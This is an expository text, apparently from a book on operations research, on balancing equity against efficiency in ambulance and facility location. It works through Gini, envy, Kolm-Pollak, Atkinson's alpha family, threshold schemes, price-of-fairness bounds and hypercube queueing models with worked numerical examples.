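Location studies commonly judge plans by the mean distance and a measure of inequality. *Inequality measures and equitable locations* (Ogryczak, 2009) gives general conditions under which combining the two does not lead to worse distances for the sake of equality. Half the average absolute difference meets these conditions when its weight is at most 1.

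According to *Equity-efficiency bicriteria location with squared Euclidean distances*, economists regard another property, the principle of transfers, as mandatory for a measure of equity. Applied to waiting times, the principle requires measured inequality to fall when a badly served zone's wait gets a minute shorter and a better-served zone's wait gets a minute longer, as long as the two don't change places. The paper states that the sum of absolute differences satisfies this principle. The Gini coefficient does too. But a transfer leaves the total wait unchanged, so the principle doesn't rule out plans that make the total worse. A good objective needs to satisfy the principle and also never get worse when a zone improves.

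### Using the same weights in both terms

The derivation works only if the mean and the difference give each zone the same weight. Suppose the planner weights the mean by calls but counts zones equally in the difference, and sets $\beta$ to 1. P3 then scores 10.84. If Village's wait fell from 12 minutes to 9, the mean would drop by only 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 minutes, because Village makes 5% of the calls. Half the average difference would rise by 0.22, because Village would now have a shorter wait than the other two zones. The score would worsen to 10.92, so the optimizer would reject this change even though it helps the zone the penalty was meant to protect.

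Consistent weights solve this, but the planner still has to choose them, and the choice largely determines the plan. The table gives the expected longer wait, in minutes, under three sets of weights.

| Plan | Zones counted equally | Weighted by calls | Weighted by the square root of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 17.1 | **7.7** | 11.6 |
| P2 | 14.3 | 8.5 | **11.2** |
| P3 | **11.8** | 10.7 | 11.3 |
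| P4 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

If zones are weighted by calls, P1 is best for every safe value of $\beta$. Two random callers are both from City 64% of the time, so Village's long wait seldom matters. If zones count equally, P3 is best for every $\beta$, even with no penalty ($\beta = 0$). Square-root weighting is a compromise with no special justification. With it, P2 overtakes P1 once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.42. A safe penalty guarantees that the optimizer wastes nothing, but it can be too weak to change a plan that neglects 5% of callers.

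For benefits, where more is better, the counterpart is the mean multiplied by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. This equals the expected value of the smaller of two benefits drawn at random, so it never falls when someone gains. Alem, Caunhye and Moreno (2021), in *Revisiting Gini for equitable humanitarian logistics*, use an objective of this form to decide where to store relief supplies for floods and landslides in the state of Rio de Janeiro. They multiply the share of need that a plan covers by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, partly to rule out a plan that helps nobody, since such a plan is perfectly equal.

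Their measure compares the amount of need covered in each area, regardless of how much need the area has. In the running example, a plan that covered every call would count as unequal, with a coefficient of 0.5, because it would cover 80 calls in City and only 5 in Village. Full coverage would still score best if the planner could afford it, because the objective rises with every additional call covered. With a smaller budget, the objective would shift supplies toward small areas.

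Alem and colleagues also found that formulas other researchers use in place of the Lorenz curve can lead to very different decisions, some of which are much less equal when measured by the original coefficient. The formula at the start of this section agrees exactly with the Lorenz curve when every zone has the same weight. One alternative they describe weights groups by population, which can give a different result. Readers comparing two published Gini results therefore need to check what unit each is based on.

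### Variance, mean deviation and other penalties

Variance is the average squared difference from the mean, and mean absolute deviation is the average difference without squaring, ignoring sign. With zones counted equally, the variances of P1 to P4 are 77.6, 24.2, 0.9 and 0, and the mean absolute deviations are 8.2, 4.2, 0.9 and 0 minutes. Minimizing either measure alone selects P4.

The mean plus half the mean absolute deviation is safe. It equals the result of taking the larger of each zone's wait and the overall mean, then averaging across zones, and neither quantity rises when a wait is cut. No weight on variance is safe in every case, because squaring makes the penalty grow faster than the gap. If the planner adds a tenth of the variance to the mean in P1, cutting City's wait from 5 minutes to 4 lowers the mean by 0.33 but raises the penalty by 0.53, so the objective gets worse.

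Researchers disagree about whether variance and mean absolute deviation satisfy the principle of transfers. Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, list both as failing. Chen and Hooker accept both measures, when divided by the mean, under a version that requires only that a transfer not make the score worse. Mean absolute deviation satisfies that version but not one that requires every transfer to improve the score, because a transfer between two zones on the same side of the mean leaves it unchanged. Horton and colleagues are mistaken about variance. Moving a small amount $\varepsilon$ of waiting from a zone with wait $a$ to one with a shorter wait $b$ leaves the mean unchanged and changes the sum of squares by $-2\varepsilon(a-b-\varepsilon)$, so variance falls as long as $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the gap $a-b$.

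In Shenzhen, Tao and colleagues optimized the same hospitals under ten measures. Minimizing the variance left many hospitals close to the model's minimum of 20 doctors, which they considered unrealistic. Mean absolute deviation and the Gini coefficient gave more plausible hospital sizes. They ultimately recommended mean absolute deviation, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and the Palma ratio, which compares the top 10% with the bottom 40%.

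The Gini coefficient can also take longer to optimize than other measures. Horton and colleagues reproduce tests by Barbati and Bruno on random maps with 60 demand points and 60 candidate sites. Choosing the best two sites took an average of 43 seconds for the longest distance, 166 for mean absolute deviation, 1,206 for variance and 4,022 for the Gini coefficient. For ten sites, the solver failed to finish at least one of the Gini problems within two hours. The computer was old, but the number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of points, and 60 points already form 1,770 pairs.

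Horton and colleagues propose a penalty that avoids comparing pairs. Their Kolm-Pollak measure is the single wait that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual unequal waits. For waiting times, with $H$ for the total number of calls, it is

$$K = \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{H}\sum_i h_i\, e^{\kappa t_i}\right)$$

where a larger $\kappa$ gives more weight to long waits. Each term rises with its own zone's wait, so the measure is safe for any fixed positive $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, P1 to P4 score 8.2, 7.9, 10.4 and 15.0. P2 wins even though every call counts equally, because the exponential gives Village's 25-minute wait far more weight than an average would. The planner can drop the logarithm and the constants without changing the best plan, which leaves a sum like that of the p-median model. Horton and colleagues solved problems with over 200 million yes-or-no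 variables for New York City this way.

Setting $\kappa$ is difficult because it depends on the scale of the waits in a plan the solver has not yet found. Horton and colleagues estimate $\kappa$, solve the problem, check how much aversion to inequality the resulting plan reflects, and solve again if necessary. In their tests, the second run matched the intended aversion almost exactly every time.

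### Envy

The Gini coefficient measures gaps in service between pairs of zones, while envy attributes each gap to the zone that is worse off. Espejo and colleagues introduced the minimum envy location problem in 2009. Chanta adapted it to ambulances, reasoning that people mind getting worse service than others but don't mind getting better service.

If all zones have equal weight, this makes no difference to the plan. Each gap leaves one zone worse off, so total envy is the sum of the gaps. For P1 to P4, that is 40, 24, 4 and 0 minutes. Dividing total envy by the number of zones times the sum of their waits gives the Gini coefficient. *Fairness in Maximal Covering Location Problems* (2022) builds its Gini index from envy in a similar way, but compares how much demand each facility covers, so the index measures equality between facilities rather than between the people they serve.

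Envy becomes a different objective once the planner weights it. Chanta multiplies each zone's envy by its share of the calls. A 10-minute gap between City and Village then counts 16 times as much when City is behind as when Village is. Chanta also includes backup ambulances, since the nearest one may be out. With $h_i$ now standing for zone $i$'s share of the calls, and $d_i^{(l)}$ for the distance from zone $i$ to its $l$-th nearest open station, the objective is

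$$\text{minimize } \sum_l \sum_i \sum_k w_l\, h_i\, \max\!\left(0,\; d_i^{(l)} - d_k^{(l)}\right)$$

where $w_l$ is the probability that the $l$-th nearest ambulance is the one that answers. With five ambulances in Hanover County, it is about 0.70 for the nearest and 0.19 for the second nearest.

If we ignore backup, the weighted envy in the running example is 2.3 for P1, 1.7 for P2, 0.4 for P3 and 0 for P4, so minimizing envy alone also leads to levelling down. If the planner instead multiplies each gap by the call shares of both zones, total envy equals half the average absolute difference between callers. It can then serve as the safe penalty, alongside a mean that is also weighted by calls.

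Envy is as hard to compute as the Gini coefficient, for the same reason. A commercial solver took about six hours on a problem with 30 zones, 15 stations and five ambulances. Chanta therefore wrote a search procedure that took a few seconds. It swaps one station at a time and keeps a list of recent swaps to avoid returning to the same solutions. Hanover County has more zones but only 16 stations, so there are 4,368 ways to choose five of them, and Chanta could check the results by trying every combination.

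### The results in Hanover County

Compared with the maximal covering model, minimizing the Gini coefficient with five ambulances halved the number of calls within reach and lowered the coefficient by only about a fifth.

| Objective | Calls within reach (of 1,711) | Gini coefficient | Weighted envy | Farthest zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal covering | 1,559 | 0.316 | 78.8 | 12 miles |
| Minimum Gini | 776 | 0.253 | 146.5 | 8 miles |
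| Minimum envy | 1,524 | 0.314 | 63.8 | 12 miles |

Chanta attributes this to the equal weighting of zones, which is probably part of the reason. Dividing by the mean may be another, since the optimizer can lower the coefficient by moving stations away from nearby zones.

Chanta's results for larger fleets show the same pattern. The lowest Gini coefficient rose with each added ambulance, from 0.253 with five to 0.2695 with ten, while the number of calls within reach rose from 776 to 1,674. If these figures are true minimums, keeping the five stations of the Gini plan and opening any five others would leave no zone farther from an ambulance but would still raise the coefficient. The model had to open a station for each ambulance. If it had been free to leave ambulances unused, it would have used only five of the ten, levelling down service across the whole county.

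Chanta's thesis mistakenly treats minimizing the Gini coefficient as equivalent to minimizing its numerator, the sum of the differences. The two would be equivalent if the mean were fixed, as it is in Shenzhen, but in Hanover County the mean distance depends on where the stations are. The mistake may not have affected the published plans, because the Gini model has a lower Gini coefficient than the covering and envy models for every fleet size.

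The envy model did much better on coverage. With five ambulances, it covered only 35 fewer calls than maximal covering did. With ten, it covered 27 fewer calls (1.6%) and had less than half as much envy (35.3 against 72.5). Chanta had not expected this, since equity and coverage usually conflict. Much of the result comes from the weights, which make a busy zone's envy count heavily, so the optimizer puts stations close to busy zones, as a covering model does.

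The comparison also favors the envy model, which is bound to score best on its own measure. That measure includes the distance to backup stations, which none of the other models took into account. The envy model's plan for five ambulances has a Gini coefficient of 0.314, barely more equal than the maximal covering plan's 0.316. Its farthest zone is 12 miles from an ambulance, compared with 8 miles under the Gini and p-center models. A planner who wants to protect the most remote places in Hanover County would have to combine the envy objective with a coverage floor.

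## Balancing fairness against efficiency in one formula

A welfare function balances fairness against efficiency without a separate penalty for inequality. It scores each zone's service and adds up the scores. Improving bad service raises the total more than improving good service by the same amount.

### The α family

The best-known welfare functions form a family with a single parameter, the inequality aversion α, which is unrelated to the reliability level α used for coverage floors. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, credit this family to the economist Atkinson, who in 1970 took a formula for how much people dislike risk and used it to describe how much a society dislikes inequality.

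The formula needs benefits, where more is better, so the planner first has to turn waits into benefits. In the running example, let a zone's benefit $b_i$ be 30 minutes minus its response time. P1 then gives City 25 minutes of benefit, Town 22 and Village 5. With $h_i$ for the number of calls, the score of a plan is

$$W_\alpha = \sum_i h_i\,\frac{b_i^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \ \text{ for } \alpha \neq 1, \qquad W_1 = \sum_i h_i \ln b_i$$

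At α = 0, the score is the total benefit. At α = 1, it is the sum of the logarithms of callers' benefits, which ranks plans in the same order as the product of those benefits, the Bernoulli-Nash welfare function. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin.

At α = 2 each term becomes $-h_i/b_i$, so the best plan is the one with the smallest sum of calls divided by benefit:

| Plan | City | Town | Village | Sum |
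|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 80/25 = 3.20 | 15/22 = 0.68 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 4.88 |
| P2 | 80/24 = 3.33 | 15/19 = 0.79 | 5/12 = 0.42 | **4.54** |
| P3 | 80/20 = 4.00 | 15/18 = 0.83 | 5/18 = 0.28 | 5.11 |
| P4 | 80/15 = 5.33 | 15/15 = 1.00 | 5/15 = 0.33 | 6.67 |

P2 is better because its sum is lower. Village makes only 5% of the calls but accounts for a fifth of P1's sum, because its benefit under P1 is so small. Moving to P2 cuts Village's term by 0.58 and adds only 0.24 to the terms for City and Town combined.

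Scores for different values of α are in different units. To compare them, the planner can convert each score into the single wait that, if every caller had it, would be exactly as good as the waits being scored. The Kolm-Pollak measure is also a wait of this kind.

| α | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total) | **6.45 min** | 7.35 min | 10.40 min | 15 min |
| 1 (product) | **7.37 min** | 7.62 min | 10.42 min | 15 min |
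| 2 | 9.52 min | **7.97 min** | 10.43 min | 15 min |
| 6 | 20.91 min | 10.58 min | **10.51 min** | 15 min |
| No limit (maximin) | 25 min | 18 min | **12 min** | 15 min |

P1 scores highest when α is below about 1.2, P2 when α is between about 1.2 and 5.9, and P3 when α is above that. P4 never scores highest, because P3 gives every zone more benefit and the score rises with each zone's benefit. The α family therefore can't cause levelling down at any α.

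Chen and Hooker give the rate at which α trades one person's benefit against another's. If one person has benefit $b_j$ and another has a smaller benefit $b_i$, a small gain for the worse-off person offsets a loss $(b_j/b_i)^\alpha$ times as large for the better-off one. Under P1 a City caller has five times the benefit of a Village caller, so a minute saved for one Village caller is worth 5 City minutes at α = 1 and 25 at α = 2. City has 16 callers for each one in Village, so making every Village response slightly faster and every City response slower by the same amount is worthwhile at α = 2 but not at α = 1.

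The rate also falls as Village's benefit approaches City's. Under P2 a City caller has only twice the benefit of a Village caller, and at α = 2 a Village minute counts as much as 4 City minutes. Maximin's priority for Village does not shrink in this way, so it selected P3 even when another plan reached City in 6 minutes, Town in 9 and Village in 13. If the planner adds that plan to the list, it scores best for every α from 1 to 28. Someone who wants priority for Village and also accepts Harsanyi's objection to maximin can use a moderate α.

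### What counts as zero benefit

These results depend on the choice of 30 minutes as the point where benefit reaches zero. With 60 minutes, P1 would win at α = 2, because benefits of 55 in City and 35 in Village are much closer in proportion than 25 and 5. With 26 minutes, P2 would win even at α = 1. The α family compares benefits by their ratios, so multiplying every benefit by the same number changes no ranking, but adding a constant can. Under the Kolm-Pollak measure, adding a constant changes no ranking but multiplying can, so the measure needs no zero point, though its setting depends on the units.

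The weights matter at least as much. If every zone counts equally, P3 ranks first for every α, including zero. A planner could therefore set α to 0, which sounds indifferent to inequality, and still get the plan that protects Village most. *Fairness in Maximal Covering Location Problems* applies the α family to another unit, the demand that each facility captures. A high α in that model evens out enrolment between schools or traffic between routers, but it doesn't protect people who live far from any of them.

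### The Bernoulli-Nash product

In *Efficiency and Fairness in Ambulance Planning*, Jagtenberg (2016) argues for α = 1, presenting maximizing the product as a compromise between maximizing the total and giving everyone equal service. Jagtenberg considers equal service unfair because remote people take far more resources to serve.

Its effect is easiest to see with two villages and one ambulance, which can wait anywhere on the road between them. The road has length 1, and a village's benefit is 1 minus its distance from the ambulance. Maximizing the total puts the ambulance in the larger village, and maximin puts it halfway. For the product, the planner maximizes $d_1 \ln(1-r) + d_2 \ln r$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the villages' shares of the calls and $r$ is the ambulance's distance from the first village. Setting the derivative to zero gives $r = d_2$. If the first village makes 80% of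 the calls, the ambulance waits a fifth of the way along the road from that village.

The compromise can still substantially reduce the share of calls answered in time. In another of Jagtenberg's examples, two places 30 minutes apart make 90% and 10% of the calls, the response time limit is 12 minutes, and each of two ambulances is busy 30% of the time. If both ambulances are stationed in the larger place, they answer 81.97% of calls in time. Maximizing the product puts one in each place, which lowers the share to 70.17%. The smaller place's chance of timely help rises from under 1% to 70%, while the larger one's falls from 91% to 70%.

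Another argument for α = 1 comes from bargaining theory. Nash showed in 1950 that, for two bargainers, maximizing the product of their benefits follows from a short list of conditions. Jagtenberg suggests imagining two communities bargaining over shared ambulances, with no ambulances if they fail to agree. Chen and Hooker object that one of Nash's conditions requires the outcome to stay the same when someone rescales one party's benefits. If the scale of each party's benefits has no meaning, nobody can say that Village is worse off than City, and that comparison is the reason for wanting fairness. Their second objection is that a bargain from an unfair starting point can end unfairly. The theory explains what two self-interested parties might settle on, which is a weak reason for a county to adopt α = 1.

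A more practical problem is that a single zone with zero benefit makes the whole product zero. The cabin 40 minutes away has no benefit on a 30-minute scale, so every plan scores zero and the planner can't tell P3 from P4. This is the hostage problem again, and it occurs whenever α is 1 or more. When α is below 1, a zone with zero benefit adds nothing to the sum, so the other zones still determine the ranking.

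### Air ambulances in Norway

*Introducing fairness in Norwegian air ambulance base location planning* (Jagtenberg, Vollebergh and colleagues, 2021) used values of α below 1 for this reason. Norway's government wants a doctor-staffed ambulance to reach 90% of the population within 45 minutes. The researchers defined a resident's benefit as the probability that a helicopter from the nearest base arrives within that limit, and because a probability has a natural zero, they didn't have to invent one.

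They treated each of the 428 municipalities as a single point, weighted it by population, and allowed a base in any of them. The response time was 5.5 minutes of preparation plus the flight time at 220 km/h, with random variation of up to 10% either way. They assumed a helicopter was always free at the nearest base. They then placed eight bases from scratch, a number earlier work had found sufficient to cover 95% of the population.

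| α | Municipalities with no chance of timely help |
|---|---|
| 0 (total) | 13 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 1 |
| 1 (product) | 0 |

The most efficient plan (α = 0) leaves the far north without cover. Setting α to 0.5 only moves two bases in the south, which gives one more municipality some chance of cover. Between 0.5 and 0.7, bases move north and all but one of the gaps disappear. The plan for 0.9 is close to the one for 0.7. Because most of the change happens between 0.5 and 0.7, a planner who tried only 0 and 0.5 would conclude that fairness makes little difference.

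Jagtenberg and colleagues recommend an α close to 1, which keeps most of the product's fairness but still works when a municipality has no chance of coverage. They consider the product impractical for Norway because giving everyone some chance would take many more bases. However, their own eight-base plan, optimized for the product, gives every municipality some chance. Their objection applies better to the existing network of twelve bases, where the far north stays uncovered even after two bases are moved.

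An α just below 1 has a side effect, which a small example in their appendix brings out. Four municipalities lie in a row, with 70% of the demand in the first and 10% in each of the others, and the planner can open one base. These are the chances of timely help:

| Base in | First (70%) | Second (10%) | Third (10%) | Fourth (10%) | Calls reached in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
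| Second | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The product is zero for every possible site. Maximizing the total puts the base in the first municipality, and an α above about 0.78 puts it in the second. At α = 0.9, the formula raises each probability to the power 0.1, which turns 50% into 0.93 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. A 50% chance therefore counts almost as much as certainty, and the score is close to the share of people who have any chance at all. Moving the base gives the third municipality a chance but reduces timely responses by a third overall. A planner who uses an α near 1 should check that the plan doesn't give many people only a small chance of a timely response.

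Jagtenberg and colleagues also started from the twelve existing bases and asked which to move. The total and α = 0.9 gave the same answer, whether one base was moved or two. One existing base in the west was redundant, and moving it north improved the result under both objectives. They call this comforting for decision-makers, since the best move doesn't depend on anyone's aversion to inequality. The finding is reassuring for that decision, although they compared only two values of α.

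When the limit was lowered to 30 minutes, both objectives still put the first new base north of Oslo, but they put the second in different places. The total put it in the Oslo region, where it improved service for many people from moderate to very good. Setting α to 0.9 put it in the north, where it improved service for fewer people, from very poor to moderate. In the tests from scratch, the two objectives differed more when there were fewer bases.

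These models take longer to solve because the curve isn't linear. For the product, Jagtenberg's thesis replaces the logarithm with a set of straight lines that touch it from above. The solver finds the best plan for those lines, checks where they overstate the logarithm by more than a set tolerance, adds a new line there and solves again. In the Norwegian study, placing eight bases took 14 seconds with the total as the objective and 6.7 minutes with α = 0.9, which is fast enough for a decision a country makes once in several years.

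### Threshold schemes

The usual complaint about α is that a value such as 2 is hard to interpret. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* starts from the intuition that those in greatest need deserve priority, "but not at unlimited cost". It uses a parameter that practitioners are meant to understand, a threshold Δ measured in the units of benefit, here minutes.

Chen and Hooker describe two such schemes, both of which began as proposals for two people by Williams and Cookson in 2000. The first favors the worse-off person while the two benefits are within Δ of each other. When the gap is wider, the scheme treats further help as too costly and maximizes the total. In the version for many people, everyone within Δ of the lowest benefit, $b_{\min}$, counts as if they had the lowest. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every plan, the planner maximizes

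$$\sum_i h_i \max(b_i - \Delta,\; b_{\min})$$

When Δ is 6 minutes, P3 scores slightly higher than P1. Under P3, City and Town are within 6 minutes of the lowest benefit, so each of the 100 calls counts as 18 and the score is 1,800. Under P1, City and Town are far above Village, so their calls count as 19 and 16, Village's count as 5, and the score is 1,785. When Δ is 5 minutes, P1 scores higher, at 1,880.

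The second scheme maximizes the total until inequality becomes too great. A zone that is already more than Δ above the lowest earns no credit for further improvement, so the planner maximizes

$$\sum_i h_i \min(b_i,\; b_{\min} + \Delta)$$

The table gives the settings that lead to each plan.

| Rule | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α family | α below 1.2 | 1.2 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| First scheme (priority within Δ) | Δ below 5.8 min | never | above 5.8 min |
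| Second scheme (no credit beyond Δ) | Δ above 18.9 min | 8.2 to 18.9 min | below 8.2 min |

A larger Δ means more protection in the first scheme and less in the second, so a document that gives only "Δ = 10 minutes" is ambiguous.

The schemes also treat a zone that is far behind in opposite ways. Under P1, Village's benefit is 17 minutes below Town's. The first scheme, with Δ = 6, gives Village no priority even though it is worst off, so one more minute there adds 5 points, the same as in a plain total. In the second scheme, with Δ = 10, one more minute in Village adds 100 points, because it also raises the level up to which City and Town earn credit. The second scheme fits an ambulance service better, because the worry there is a place that has fallen far behind. The first suits cases such as the incurable patient, whose treatment would otherwise absorb nearly all of a health budget.

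Chen and Hooker point out that in the first scheme, benefits within the threshold don't affect the score unless they are the lowest. At Δ = 6, P3 would score the same if City's response slowed from 10 minutes to 12. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* fixes this with a sequence of problems like the one for leximin, except that each problem gives only limited priority to the person whose turn it is. The sequence took at most 18 seconds to solve for each value of Δ, both on a healthcare problem and on one of siting disaster shelters.

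### The price of fairness

Each of these rules gives up some total benefit. The price of fairness is the share given up:

$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{\text{best possible total} - \text{total under the fair plan}}{\text{best possible total}}$$

In the running example, P1 has the highest total benefit, at 2,355 minutes over 100 calls. P2's total is 2,265 minutes, which is 90 minutes, or 3.8%, less than P1's. P3's total is 1,960 minutes, which is 16.8% less than P1's.

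| Plan | Benefit per call | Price of fairness | Lowest benefit | Shortfall from the best possible lowest benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 23.55 min | 0% | 5 min | 72% |
| P2 | 22.65 min | 3.8% | 12 min | 33% |
| P3 | 19.60 min | 16.8% | 18 min | 0% |
| P4 | 15.00 min | 36.3% | 15 min | 17% |

The last column shows how far the worst-served zone falls below the level that maximin would give it. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis analyzed both this loss and the loss of efficiency in their 2012 paper. Moving from P1 to P2 reduces the total by 3.8% and cuts Village's shortfall by more than half.

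These percentages depend on how benefit is measured. If benefit were 60 minutes minus the wait, P3's price of fairness would be 7.4% instead of 16.8%, even though no one's service would change. If benefit is measured in covered calls, P2's price of fairness is 16% and P3's is 100%. Readers therefore need to know what the total consists of before they can treat a low price of fairness as good news.

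### Worst-case bounds

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, asked how high the price can go. For $n$ people, they proved that it is at most

$$1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n}-1}{n} \ \text{ for the product}, \qquad 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} \ \text{ for maximin}$$

Their 2012 paper extended this to every positive α, with a bound that rises with α and with the number of people.

| People | Product (α = 1) | Maximin |
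|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% |

A communication network shows how the worst case arises. Two links in a row can each carry one unit of traffic. Two short connections use one link each, and a long connection uses both. Serving only the short connections gives the highest total, 2 units. Maximin gives each of the three connections half a unit, for a total of 1.5. This 25% loss equals the bound for three people. Like Village, the long connection uses more resources than the others, because each unit it receives takes one unit from each short connection.

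One of the two main assumptions behind the bounds is that everyone has the same maximum benefit, meaning the most they could get if the planner ignored everyone else. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) drops this assumption and finds that the price can be highest when one person's maximum is large and everyone else's is very small. It also tightens the original bound for the product, from 8.6% to 6.7% for two people with equal maximums.

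The other assumption is that the set of achievable benefits is convex, which means that any mixture of two achievable outcomes is also achievable. This holds for a network that can split its capacity in any proportion, but it can fail for a county choosing station sites, because the county can't open a fraction of a station. Suppose two equally busy hamlets share one ambulance, which can wait at any of three sites. The first site gives the hamlets benefits of 20 and 1, the second gives 1 and 20, and the third, up a side valley, gives 5 and 5. Each hamlet's maximum benefit is 20, so the first assumption holds. The third site is best under both maximin and the product, because 5 × 5 is more than 20 × 1. Its total benefit is 10, compared with 21 at either of the other sites, so the price of fairness is 52%, far above the bounds of 11.1% and 8.6%.

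Bertsimas and colleagues note that randomizing between outcomes makes the set convex if the planner counts expected benefits. An ambulance that spent half its time at each of the first two sites would give each hamlet an average of 10.5, for the full total of 21. A later section discusses whether services can alternate between plans this way.

The usual definition of α = 1 also fails here because plans can't be mixed. Engineers call it proportional fairness because, when the set is convex, no move away from the best plan produces percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. None of the four plans in the running example meets this condition. Moving from P1 to P2 raises Village's benefit by 140% and lowers City's by 4% and Town's by 14%, for a net gain of 1.8% when weighted by calls. Moving back is also a net gain, of 2.8%, because each percentage starts from a different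 base. P1 has the larger product, so the formula still gives an answer, but the planner can't defend it on the grounds that no alternative offers larger proportional gains than losses.

Even where both assumptions hold, the bounds don't help a county much. If each caller counts as a person, then for 100 callers the bounds guarantee only that maximizing the product reduces efficiency by no more than 81%, which rules out almost nothing. The actual loss depends on the map, so the planner has to calculate it.

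### Prices on real maps

*Fairness and Efficiency*, a study from Ruhr University Bochum, examined the trade-off between fairness and total coverage for a German ambulance provider. The researchers tested two fairness goals in turn, the coverage of the worst-covered area and the Gini coefficient of coverage, and used the ε-constraint method to find the best compromises between each goal and total coverage. They found that giving up a small amount of coverage could make the service much fairer, and that the conflict was milder than people generally assume, especially in a metropolitan region.

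In Hanover County, too, the first steps away from the most efficient plan reduced efficiency only slightly, but the last ones reduced it greatly. The Bochum result is therefore believable for the first steps, but it doesn't carry over to the last ones or to a thinly populated region where each additional place needs its own base.

Ignoring fairness can also keep an efficient plan from being adopted. *The Price of Fairness* describes proposals for rescheduling flights that would greatly reduce the total cost of delays. Most were never put into practice because some airlines would have been worse off. The efficient total used to calculate the price of fairness may therefore be unachievable, in which case the formula overstates how much efficiency is lost to fairness.

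### Choosing α

Bertsimas and colleagues suggest choosing α from curves that plot the loss in total benefit and the loss in the lowest benefit against α. They prefer worst-case curves, which need no data on the case at hand, but mention calculating the curves from past cases as an alternative. Curves from past cases are better for station planning, because the worst-case bounds may not hold there and are too loose to distinguish most plans.

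A county board can choose a plan without seeing α. The planner can solve the model for many values of α, collect the different plans that result, and show the board how long help would take to reach each place under each plan. In the running example, every α leads to one of three plans. The board can then decide whether a response 7 minutes faster in Village is worth one that is 1 minute slower in City and 3 minutes slower in Town. Residents can debate that decision at a public meeting, but they could hardly debate whether α should be 1 or 2.

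The planner should include plans that no value of α selects, such as good compromises found with the ε-constraint method, so that using the formula doesn't narrow the choice unnoticed. The presentation should also give waits in minutes and calls answered late, because the price of fairness depends on where zero is set.

Some decisions recur too often for a board to look at plans each time. Air traffic managers, for example, reassign landing slots whenever the weather is bad. Bertsimas and colleagues argue that α should then be a long-term choice, because airlines with competing interests would be unlikely to accept a balance between fairness and efficiency that depended on each day's data. The board can still compare plans for a few past or invented cases, and the planner can work out which α fits its choices. Preferring P2 to both P1 and P3 puts α between 1.2 and 5.9. If the board would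 have kept P1 had the alternative reached Village in 20 minutes instead of 18, the range narrows to between 1.2 and 1.4. If no single value fits all of the board's choices, the α family is the wrong formula for its views, and the planner might add a coverage floor or try a threshold scheme. If one does fit, the planner should record it with the zero point and the weights, because the same α with a different zero point can lead to a different plan.

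## Testing whether a fair plan stays fair in operation

The response times in P1 to P4, like basic covering models, assume that each zone's nearest ambulance is free when someone calls. Under that assumption, City, with three ambulances, and Village, with one, count as equally well covered. But if each ambulance is busy 30% of the time, independently of the others, a caller in Village is about 11 times as likely as a caller in City to find every nearby ambulance busy (30% against 2.7%).

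Daskin's expected coverage model accounts for ambulances being busy, but it assumes that every ambulance is busy for the same fraction of the time. In a quiet area, the actual fraction depends less on local calls than on how often dispatchers send the ambulance elsewhere.

### The hypercube model

Larson presented a way to calculate each vehicle's workload separately in *Hypercube Queuing Model for Facility Location and Redistricting in Urban Emergency Services* (1973) and in a 1974 article with the same title. The model describes the service at any moment by listing which vehicles are free (0) and which are busy (1). Three vehicles have eight possible states, which the textbook section *Hypercube Queueing Model* represents as the corners of a cube. The model is named for the higher-dimensional cubes needed to represent more vehicles.

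The planner supplies the call rate in each zone, the average time a vehicle spends on a call, and a list for each zone that ranks the vehicles by preference. A call goes to the first free vehicle on its zone's list. In the long run, the service must enter each state as often as it leaves it, which gives one equation per state. Solving these equations gives the share of time the service spends in each state, which the planner can use to work out workloads, travel times and how often vehicles leave their own areas.

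Suppose the running example has two ambulances, one in City, which also serves Town, and one in Village. A call comes every 90 minutes on average and occupies an ambulance for an hour. Dispatchers send the nearest free ambulance, and a neighboring service takes the call if both are out. Let $P_{10}$ be the share of time when City's ambulance is out and Village's is free. Its equation, in events per hour, is

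$$P_{10}\left(\tfrac{2}{3} + 1\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.95\; P_{00} + P_{11}$$

The service leaves this state when a new call takes Village's ambulance or when City's ambulance finishes. It enters the state when City or Town calls while both ambulances are free, or when Village's ambulance finishes while both are out. Solving all the equations together gives these shares:

| Both free | Only City's out | Only Village's out | Both out |
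|---|---|---|---|
| 52.9% | 27.2% | 8.1% | 11.8% |

The two ambulances are busy 29.4% of the time on average, City's 38.9% and Village's 19.9%. The independence formula gives an 8.7% chance that both are out. The true chance is higher because when one ambulance is out, the other gets all the calls. If Village's ambulance answered only Village's calls, it would be out about 3% of the time. It is actually out about a fifth of the time, and 87% of its trips are to City and Town.

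Each added vehicle doubles the number of equations. Larson's original programs handled up to 12 vehicles, or 4,096 states. *Approximating the Performance of Urban Emergency Service Systems* (Larson, 1975) reduced the task to one equation per vehicle, but gave only approximate answers. Hua, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometrically Convergent Solution to Spatial Hypercube Queueing Models*, note that such approximations have few guarantees of accuracy. Their exact method ran more than 500 times faster than simulation on ambulance data from Minnesota and South Carolina, and a parallel version can handle more than 25 vehicles. The method also lets the average time per call differ between vehicles, which matters for rural crews with a long drive to hospital.

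The model can only be as accurate as its preference lists. *Generalized Hypercube Queueing Models with Overlapping Service Regions* (2023) compared it with a simulation whose dispatcher divided calls among the vehicles in set proportions. Their results differed most when the service was quiet, probably because dispatchers then have more free vehicles to choose from.

### What dispatch rules do to a fair plan

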